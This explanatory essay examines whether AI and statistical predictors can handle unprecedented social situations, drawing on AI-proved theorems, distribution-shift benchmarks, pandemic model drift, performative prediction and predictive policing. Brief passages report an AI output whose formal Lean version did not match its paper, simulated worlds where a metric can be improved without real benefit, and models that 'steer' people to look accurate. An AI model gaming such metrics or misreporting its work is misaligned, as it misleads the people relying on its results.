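AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved the 47-year-old hypothesis VP ≠ VNP, and the companies published separate proofs on 23 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The next day OpenAI released nine more papers. One settles how fast large tables of numbers can be multiplied, a question open since 1969. Several of the new results share a mathematical framework, so they don't look like flukes.

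The same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

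Most proofs by people only recombine existing ideas, so saying that these proofs do the same is a weak defence of Felin and Holweg. A better one is that they were writing about models that learn to predict text. Developers can also train a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the answers that pass a check. The model then learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from records. In a footnote, Felin and Holweg allow that future systems might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they describe.

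Mathematics also differs from the employment office problem because a proof can be checked against the axioms, without intervening in the world. A system could be excellent at proofs and still have no way of knowing whether a training course works.

### Why social policy is harder to check

These proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Checking is exact and takes little effort, and a failed attempt harms nobody. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

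An employment office can test whether a training course works, but only slowly and with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 38% of jobseekers find work without the course and 40% with it. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 9,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing a thousand such ideas in separate trials would take more than 18 million jobseekers, and some of the ideas would leave people worse off. The job market might also change before the results came in. An AI system could still help by suggesting better ideas to test, but it can't shorten the wait to see whether people find jobs.

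Exact checking also covers only what someone has written in exact terms, so someone still has to compare that version with the original argument. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean version didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

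A public authority's equivalent job is to define exactly what counts as success. In some of the simulated worlds in *ACED*, one control improves the reported outcome without improving what matters. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 78% of these worlds, and Chen and colleagues could measure that because they had built the worlds and knew the true outcome. An office that records only whether people find a job within six months can't check its results this way, and it might keep paying for a course that rushes people into jobs they soon lose.

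## How well do predictions from past records hold when conditions change?

Step 5 of the argument is that systems trained on records fail in unprecedented situations. Forecasts about people are often wrong in ordinary situations too, so we can only tell how much a change in conditions worsens them if we know how accurate they were before.

### Predicting births

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a 2024 contest in which 147 researchers used information from 2020 and earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers, which include the income, education, housing and family ties of nearly 6 million people. Others used a survey that also asked about health, values and whether people wanted children, but outcomes were known for fewer than 1,400 respondents.

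The contest used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "will have a child" predictions that come true. Recall is the share of new parents that the model identifies. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low. Simple accuracy would have been misleading because only 15% of people in the registers had a child in those years. A model that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate but have an F1 score of 0.

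| F1 score | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions alone | – | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | – |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best register model found 64% of the new parents, but only 55% of the people it picked out had a child. The survey score is higher partly because more people in the survey sample became parents. When Sivak and colleagues removed that difference, the survey score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the registers. A small survey did at least as well as the records of 4 million people, mainly because its respondents had said what they intended to do.

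The ceiling comes from a simulation in which everyone acts on their intentions and the model has all the relevant information except the outcome of chance events: how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. Even this model makes some wrong predictions. The gap between the best real models and the ceiling must come from missing information, imperfect methods, or chance in other parts of life, such as a break-up. More files of the same kind would probably not close the gap, since the register model improved little after the first 100,000 training cases. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents, which suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem.

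None of this error comes from changing conditions, because the organisers divided the population at random into training and test groups, which both lived through the same years. An office forecasting at the end of 2020 would have had to train on earlier births, since the outcomes for 2021 to 2023 did not yet exist. Any change after those earlier births would have added to the error.

In an earlier US contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, such as school grades and eviction, from thousands of facts collected since the children were born. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that these predictions also did poorly. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and much less for the other outcomes. They were barely better than a simple formula with four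 variables. Here too, the training and test families came from the same group and years.

Both contests support Birhane's doubts about predicting what a particular person will do. But they are not evidence for step 5, because conditions didn't change between training and testing.

### Measuring the cost of change

The obvious way to measure the cost of change is to subtract a model's accuracy in the new conditions from its accuracy in the old ones. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out a problem with this: the new cases may simply be harder to predict. In 2023 Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used a measure that allows for this, called relative regret:

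relative regret = (old model's error on new cases / lowest error that a model of the same type could achieve on them) − 1.

Suppose a model is wrong about 15% of old cases and 25% of new ones. If a model trained on the new cases would still be wrong about 24% of them, the old model's relative regret is 25/24 − 1, or about 4%, and retraining would hardly help. If a retrained model could get the error back down to 15%, the relative regret is 25/15 − 1, or about 67%, and the old model is outdated.

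### How large the losses are, and which shift causes them

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from health care, education, finance and public policy. They trained each model on some groups or places and tested it on others. With the best standard methods, the loss of accuracy ranged from 1.25 to 34.49 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points when models predicted who receives food stamps in a new region, and by 34.49 points when they predicted whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. In eight of the 15 tasks, the loss was about 5 points or less. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which standard methods lost accuracy, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such losses are.

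Some of the 19 methods were designed to cope with shifts, but none eliminated the gap. Those that reduced it were mostly less accurate in the old setting rather than more accurate in the new one.

To find out which kind of shift causes the losses, Liu and colleagues compared a model's errors in the two places on the kinds of cases that occur in both. They attributed any extra errors on these cases in the new place to conditional shift, and the rest of the loss to covariate shift. Among 169 pairs of places with losses of more than 8 points, conditional shift was the main cause in at least 80%.

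One of their models, trained on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Most of the loss came from conditional shift. Liu and colleagues guessed that language might be the reason, because the data didn't record how well people spoke English. Adding this variable reduced the loss to 2.1 points. This fits the view that conditional shifts often come from missing variables, but someone had to know enough about Puerto Rico to think of language. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the model to South Dakota.

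The team later extended the study to eight datasets and 45 methods. In its August 2025 version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) still finds that conditional shift is the most common kind and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

The two benchmarks support different conclusions about whether an office can choose a model by its accuracy on existing files. In TableShift, models that were more accurate in the old setting also tended to be more accurate in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Liu and colleagues found that this relationship is often weak when conditional shift is strong. For the move to Puerto Rico, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation between models. Part of the difference may arise because TableShift's figure combines easy and hard tasks. Models of an easy task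 usually do well in both settings, which can raise the overall correlation but doesn't help an office choose between models for one task.

The two studies also point to different causes. Gardner and colleagues found that losses were larger where the overall rate of the outcome had changed more. They also report, as an exploratory finding, that the remaining losses might come mainly from covariate shift. Either kind of shift can change the overall rate, so a change in the rate doesn't show which one occurred. The benchmarks also differ in their comparisons. TableShift often moves a model between groups of people, such as patients with different insurance, while Liu and colleagues mostly moved models between states or cities. When they moved models between demographic groups in well-known datasets, the relative regret was small.

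### The same place, some years later

A public authority usually worries more about using its model in the same place a few years later than about moving it to Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues highlight one natural example of this, predicting who had public health insurance in New York. A model trained on data from 2010 lost 6.4 points by 2017, and they attributed only 13% of that loss to conditional shift. The finding that conditional shift dominates rests mainly on comparisons between places, so it may not hold for change over time.

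Ordinary testing can miss change over time. Developers often hold back a random part of their data and test the model on it, as the PreFer organisers did. *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that a model can do well on such a test but fail on future data. It proposes a grid of tests, in which each row is a model trained on all the data up to a certain year and each column is a year to test it on. Each row shows whether, and how quickly, that model gets worse.

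Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that some of the loss is avoidable. Developers commonly train on older data and save the most recent data for choosing between versions of a model, which leaves a gap between the last training case and the first real one. Models did better when training included the newest cases, even with a random split of the data. Cai and Ye also found that neural networks tended to lose information about trends and seasons, and that adding an explicit representation of time improved their predictions.

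A model can also learn how conditions tend to change. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a network on millions of artificial datasets in which the causal relationships drifted over time. On 18 test datasets, eight of them artificial, it averaged 74.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternatives. This works if the drift has already begun in the records or follows a familiar pattern, but it can't predict a new law that nothing in the records points to.

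### Do causal predictors hold up better?

If critics are right that predictors fail because they lack causal structure, a predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should generalize better to new settings. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift.

For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the variables by whether they cause the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, education and past smoking count as causes. Obesity goes in a second group because it is arguably a cause, but diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure goes in a third group because diabetes makes it more likely. They then compared models that used only the causes with models that used all the variables.

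The models that used all the variables were at least as accurate as the causal models in all 16 tasks, in both the old setting and the new one. The causal models usually lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting, and in seven tasks they did little more than give the most common answer every time. In the five tasks with variables that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding these to the causes improved predictions in the new setting. That makes sense for diabetes, since high blood pressure is a useful sign of it in more than one population.

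Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict causal theory, which promises something different. Suppose the data include all the direct causes of an outcome, and the way those causes produce it never changes. Someone may then change any of the recorded variables as drastically as they like. Over all the settings Q that could result, the causal predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error. In symbols, it minimises

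max over Q of E_Q[error],

where E_Q is the average in setting Q. A predictor with the best worst case can still be worse in every ordinary case. With invented numbers, a causal predictor might be wrong 20% of the time everywhere. A predictor that uses everything might be wrong 10% of the time in the old setting, 14% in a typical new one and 40% in an extreme one. The causal predictor has the better worst case, but an office that never meets the extreme setting should use the other.

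The theory's conditions may also fail, because real records rarely contain every direct cause and an effect can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention evidence that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. If so, a model that correctly treats class size as a cause will still make mistakes when used in a different place.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out when causal knowledge helps. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is used on a population with a different skin tone. Its designers know that one symptom will look different there but are unsure about another. They can train one model that uses only causes and a second that also uses the doubtful symptom, then test both on a few patients from the new population. For linear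 models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new patients needed to identify the better model is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the two models. A large shift tends to make Δ large, so a few patients are enough. With a small shift, no method can reliably identify the better model from so few patients, but choosing the wrong one also does less harm.

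This weakens the argument that a predictor without causal knowledge will fail when conditions change. For the kinds of change in these 16 tasks, such a predictor did at least as well as one that used only known causes. The argument is more plausible when someone deliberately makes a large change, such as no longer asking claimants for proof of rent. Richens and Everitt's theorem, that an agent needs a causal model to cope with change, assumes a much wider range of changes than these tasks contain.

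### Google Flu Trends

Critics of prediction from past data often cite Google Flu Trends. In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, so Google's estimates could give earlier warning. Its engineers had chosen, from 50 million common queries, those whose frequency best matched past flu levels.

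In 2009 swine flu arrived outside the usual winter season, and Google Flu Trends underestimated it. Google revised the formula, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC recorded. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Gerd Gigerenzer explains this failure with his stable-world principle that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Flu is unstable because viruses and people's searches both keep changing. He argues that a simple rule is often better under such uncertainty. With Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and two other colleagues, he tested a rule that uses a single data point. It predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent known weekly figure. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's average error was about half of Google's.

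David Lazer and colleagues had given a different explanation in *Science* in 2014. They thought the errors were avoidable. The engineers had matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by coincidence, and the system partly detected winter instead of flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which altered what people typed. The system overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, a consistent error that anyone comparing its output with the CDC's figures could have corrected.

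Lazer and colleagues tested such a correction. Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points in the test period, while a forecast from older CDC figures alone had an error of 0.31. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC figures reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information that the CDC figures lacked.

Gigerenzer's rule also predicts from past records. It works because the record is only a week or two old and flu levels rarely jump in that time, though it always lags when an epidemic begins or peaks. Its success is better evidence for using recent data than for distrusting records, and it is consistent with Cai and Ye's finding about the newest cases. But such a rule needs outcomes that are known quickly, and a fraud investigation can take months, so an office may not have last week's fraud rate.

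### What the pandemic did to working predictors

The COVID-19 pandemic changed how people worked, travelled and used hospitals within a few weeks. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) measured how the performance of a predictor already in use changed. The US Veterans Health Administration uses it to score more than 5 million patients on their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Its formula comes from 2016 data and stayed fixed throughout the study.

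Kolla and colleagues found that 18.3% of the patients flagged at the end of 2016 for scores in the top 10% went into hospital or died within 90 days. By the end of 2020 the figure had fallen to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. They found no significant decline before the pandemic.

The formula remained almost as good at picking out the patients most at risk. The share of all patients who went into hospital or died also fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%. Dividing the flagged patients' rate by this overall rate shows that they were about 4.9 times as likely as the average patient to have one of these outcomes at the start, and 4.8 times at the end. The flagged group also contained about 48% of all patients who went into hospital or died in both years. But the formula's probabilities had become too high, with an average prediction of 3.7% against an actual rate of 3.0%. That matters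 if staff read a score as a probability, but much less if they only use it to decide whom to call first.

The pandemic may not explain all of the change. Most of the drop had already appeared in outcomes measured in March 2020, when the pandemic had just begun to affect American hospitals.

Whether a predictor seems to have failed also depends on how its performance is measured. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested research models that predict deaths after surgery at one hospital. Doctors weren't using these models. The balance between precision and recall became drastically worse in the pandemic, but another common measure, AUROC, hardly changed for some of the models. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. It depends only on how the model ranks patients,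 so it can stay high while the number of false alarms per death rises.

Some medical models continued to perform well during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital model for blood-culture tests from October 2021 to September 2022. Its developers had never trained it on COVID-19 patients, but it made predictions for 328 of them that year. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 in the original tests, and its precision, recall and probabilities showed no decline either. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also found a stable AUROC through the first wave, although the images had clearly changed.

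In these cases, the effects of a sudden, severe shock ranged from no measurable harm to a large increase in false alarms. These results are too mixed to support a general claim that predictors fail when something unprecedented happens, but they are a reason to check each predictor with more than one measure.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A pandemic changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change a model could not handle. Weather allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove certain events from the training data and see whether a model can still forecast them.

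In a 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained one version of an AI weather model on all the data and another without any tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes. Both versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed that the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the study concluded that such models can't extrapolate from weaker events.

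Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean region. These versions could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. So the model could partly handle a familiar kind of storm in an unfamiliar place, but not a storm stronger than any in its training data.

Later tests are more favourable to AI. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind more than a leading physics-based model did. They point out that those AI models were each trained to give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 44 °C, the best single forecast by this standard is 41 °C. Anyone who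 looks only at the days that reached 44 °C will find the forecast 3 degrees too low, even though nothing was wrong with it.

A fairer test asks what probability a model gave to a new record. Van Velthoven and colleagues used four AI systems that each produce dozens of forecasts for the same day. If 16 of 64 forecasts exceed the old record, the probability p is 25%. One of their measures, the Brier score, is essentially the average of

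(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. It penalises both missed records and false alarms. For heat and cold in 2022, the AI systems beat the leading physics-based system at almost every forecast length, including for temperatures far beyond the old local records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found that AI systems did better on record heat, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports improvements in several aspects of forecasting across 178 tropical cyclones.

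These results don't overturn the controlled test. The models' training data probably included similar temperatures, since a record for one place and month may be ordinary weather elsewhere. It also included strong cyclones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* offers a closer comparison. It withheld the longest and most intense rainstorms from a model called StormGen, which still generated many storms in the missing range. But StormGen only had to generate plausible storms, which is easier than forecasting when and where a particular one will strike.

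In all these tests the laws of physics stayed the same. A record heatwave follows the same equations as a mild afternoon, so what a model learns from one can carry over to the other. But a formula fitted to old benefit claims may not hold after a new law changes the rules. It would take separate tests to show whether a language model can forecast how people will respond to such a law.

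## What happens when a prediction changes the society it predicts?

A forecast about people can change what they do, or what officials do to them. In the tests of distribution shift described so far, the change had an outside cause, such as a pandemic or a move to Puerto Rico. Step 5 looks more worrying if using a predictor can make its own training data outdated.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s many economists used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these comparisons were invalid, however well the models forecast the next few months. The models' formulas summarise how people behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes the formulas.

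One of his examples is the link between inflation and output. A firm sees its own price but not everyone else's. If its price rises by more than it expected prices in general to rise, it infers that demand for its goods has grown and produces more. In simplified form,

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and each percentage point above what they expect raises output by 0.5%. In years when inflation happens to be 5%, output is 1.5% above normal. An economist with only these records would see a dependable trade-off and might advise the government to aim for 5% every year. But people would then come to expect 5%, the gap between actual and expected inflation would fall to zero, and output would return to normal.

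Lucas accepted that forecasters did well over short periods, because they kept adjusting their formulas to allow for recent errors. He also thought some effects of policy were predictable. If a government follows a fixed rule that everyone understands, an economist can work out what people will expect and how they will respond. He wrote that governments that want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

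Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Under the related Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor.

### Predictors that change their own data

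Lucas wrote about changes in policy. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied cases in which the prediction itself causes the change, and they called such predictions performative. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Standard machine learning assumes that new cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model, and write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. They then distinguish between two goals:

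- A model is stable if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model leaves it unchanged.
- A model is optimal if it has the smallest average error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, it minimises E_D(θ)[error of θ].

Suppose that police patrol a district more heavily when a model forecasts more offences, and that patrols record offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. With invented numbers,

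recorded offences = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

If the forecast starts at 0, police record 10 offences. Retraining raises the forecast to 10, and police then record 15. With further retraining, the recorded number rises to 17.5 and continues towards 20. At 20 the forecast matches the record, so the model is stable. It looks like an accurate model of a district with 20 offences, although police would record only 10 without the forecasts.

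If the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the record goes 10, 22, 36.4 and keeps growing, though in practice the police would eventually run out of officers.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth measures of error, retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. For squared error in the patrol example, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. A multiplier of 1.2 fails this condition, while a multiplier of 0.5 meets it and halves the gap to the stable forecast each time.

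The stable forecast in the patrol example is also optimal, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. Suppose a lender treats customers more harshly if it expects them to pay late. If it predicted a 50% chance of late payment for everyone, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would pay late. Raising or lowering a prediction by 10 percentage points moves the true rate 2 points in the same direction.

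Predicting 75% for group A and 25% for group B is stable because those predictions produce those same rates. But the lender gets a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) by predicting 83% and 17%, even though the actual rates of late payment are then 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions push the groups further apart, which makes customers easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. A lender that judged its models only by their accuracy in use would have a reason to make some customers pay late.

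### Feedback in police records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a model with one police officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits a district chosen at random, with probability equal to its share of recorded offences. Each discovery makes another visit to the same district more likely, so if a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering an offence in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all of their time in the second. If the two rates are equal, the final split of the officer's time depends on the starting records and luck.

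This extreme result assumes that the records contain only what the officer finds. Residents also report crimes, and Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. By the paper's formula, if reports and discoveries count equally, the district with the 10% rate ends up with about 46% of the visits, though it has 48% of the crime. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the district with the lower rate gets 27% of the visits, though it has 33% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction, which gives a discovery less weight the more often police visit the district.

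*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems using crime data from Baltimore. Racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not steadily, because changes in where crime was reported sometimes drew the police to other neighbourhoods.

Simulations depend on what their designers assume about patrols, so evidence from real patrols is more informative. In Los Angeles, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, with the days assigned at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), report that officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analyst's. The algorithm's areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime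 was similar in two divisions and lower in the third. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested.

Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such predictions. The trial compared two ways of choosing targets, so it can't show how targeting an area changes its records. The algorithm forecast burglaries and car crime, which police mostly learn about from victims, so the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe would have been weak anyway.

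In *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), the economist Ranae Jabri measured the effect of targeting itself. In November 2019 a large American police force changed the types of crime that PredPol used to choose its target areas. The software kept calculating the old targets, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare areas that officers were told to patrol with similar areas that they were not told to patrol.

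According to the 2021 version of *Algorithmic Policing*, targeting prevented about 3 serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 target areas per shift, a fall of nearly 30%. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the rise was only marginally significant. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no similar fall for Black people.

The direction of the feedback depends on the crime. Police find most traffic offences themselves, so a model trained on them would tend to confirm its own forecasts. Patrols deter burglary, so burglary forecasts that bring more patrols tend to prove too high. If recorded burglaries equalled 10 − 0.5 × forecast, and each forecast equalled the previous record, the record would go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. A police chief who took 6.7 for the natural level of burglary might withdraw the patrols that were keeping it down.

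### People who know what is being scored

People can also change their own records to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit data and invented responses, in which applicants altered details such as their number of credit lines but remained just as likely to default. Retraining can work despite such changes if they are small enough to meet the convergence condition.

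Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that, after local officials learned the formula, an unusually large number of households began to score just below the cut-off.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that some people respond to a score by improving themselves, so changing a record is not always cheating. A borrower who pays off a debt to raise her credit score may become a safer customer, while one who closes an unused account may only look like one. Causal knowledge is therefore useful here in a way it wasn't in Nastl and Hardt's tests, where predictors restricted to causes did no better than others. A symptom is a useful predictor as long as nobody has a reason to fake it. Once a benefit payment depends on the symptom, the office that pays the benefit needs to know whether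 changing the symptom also changes the outcome.

### Why accuracy on past data cannot reveal the effect

Records made before a predictor is used can't show how people will respond to it. In the patrol example, the records contain only the figure of 10 offences, which is consistent with a multiplier of 0.5, 1.2 or zero. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states more generally that once a model changes the population it scores, its training data no longer reflect its true performance.

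Later records may not reveal the forecast's effect either. Suppose the forecast has settled at 20 and police record 20 offences every week. The forecast may have doubled the number of recorded offences, or police might have recorded 20 without it. The model is equally accurate in both cases.

A model can be accurate because its predictions change the outcomes. As an extreme, hypothetical example, suppose a school gives out help based on a model's predictions, and this makes each pupil's chance of passing equal to the prediction. If the model predicts a 0% chance for everyone, everyone fails, and if it predicts 100%, everyone passes, so it is perfectly accurate in both cases. If it predicts 50% for everyone, it is right on average but doesn't indicate who will pass. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match outcomes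 on average in this way and still explain none of the variation between people. He adds that someone looking at the data might conclude that such a model has no influence and is just very good at predicting.

Retraining can add to the problem. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and the model's false positive rate rose when it later trained on the cases it had scored.

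To measure the effect, an authority has to vary the predictions. In the patrol example, the police could use a forecast of 10 in some randomly chosen weeks. If the record stays at 20, the forecast has no effect. If it falls to 15, the multiplier is 0.5. Old forecasts may also help, since the police can calculate the multiplier from the sequence 0, 10, 15, but only if nothing else changed in those weeks.

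Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that an office also has to keep a record of each prediction. Even with that record, it may be impossible to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of a person's characteristics if people with the same characteristics always get the same score and the score varies smoothly with those characteristics. Adding random variation to the scores solves this problem. Using only a few categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk", can also solve it, because people just above and just below a cutoff are similar but get different treatment.

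### Can anyone forecast correctly in public?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that it is usually possible to make a forecast that still comes true after it is published.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain their argument, which applies to elections. Suppose a pollster's published forecast of a party's vote share influences voters. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So if the result changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

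The argument fails when the response to a prediction is abrupt. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster who publishes the probability that there will be many Covid-19 cases. If the probability is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many. No single probability can be right, and a model retrained on the latest outcome would keep switching between high and low forecasts.

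One remedy is to forecast the outcome of each possible action, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts remain true whatever the government does, as long as they affect cases only through its decision. If people read them and stay home on their own, the forecasts again change the outcome they predict. Such forecasts also require knowing how distancing affects cases, which observational records alone may not show.

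Perdomo shows that randomising is another remedy. The Covid-19 forecaster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. There would be many cases about half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. More generally, he proves that an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that are right on average, even when the response is abrupt and nobody knows its form in advance. This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but predictions can be right on average and still be of little use, as these forecasts would be to anyone planning hospital beds.

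An authority can also model the response and allow for it, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls mitigation. The usual model assumes that everyone knows the formula and changes their record whenever they would benefit overall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this assumption predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that are often unrealistic, and that there may be no stable model if some people don't act strategically. Rules based on this model can also heavily burden the people who have to meet them. Even so, a roughly correct model of the response can be better than none when data are scarce.

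People often make predictions in order to change the outcome. A school might use a system that identifies pupils at risk of dropping out so that it can help them stay. Each pupil who stays because of that help then counts as a false alarm, so the more pupils the help keeps in school, the less accurate the system looks. If the school retrains the system on those outcomes without recording who got help, the system might learn that such pupils are not at risk, and the school might stop helping similar pupils. The school needs to know how many pupils would have left without the warnings. It can estimate this by withholding some warnings at random, if it is willing to leave some at-risk pupils without help.

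## Can today's AI systems handle social situations without precedent?

A society is hard to model when its members react to forecasts about themselves. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no machine can model such a society well enough to get by in it as people do. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), has a chapter called "Why machines will not master social interaction". If they are right, AI will keep failing in unprecedented social situations however much it improves.

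### The argument from complexity

In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) define artificial general intelligence as AI that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, or better. They argue that engineers could build it only by copying the workings of the human mind in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the mind will do. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

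Landgrebe and Smith also think that a machine would have to act among complex systems, such as markets and institutions. In his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features that they attribute to these systems. For example, new parts appear and old ones change their function, the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. A housing market has some of these features. When people began to let spare rooms by the night through websites, the market gained a kind of tenant missing from older rent records.

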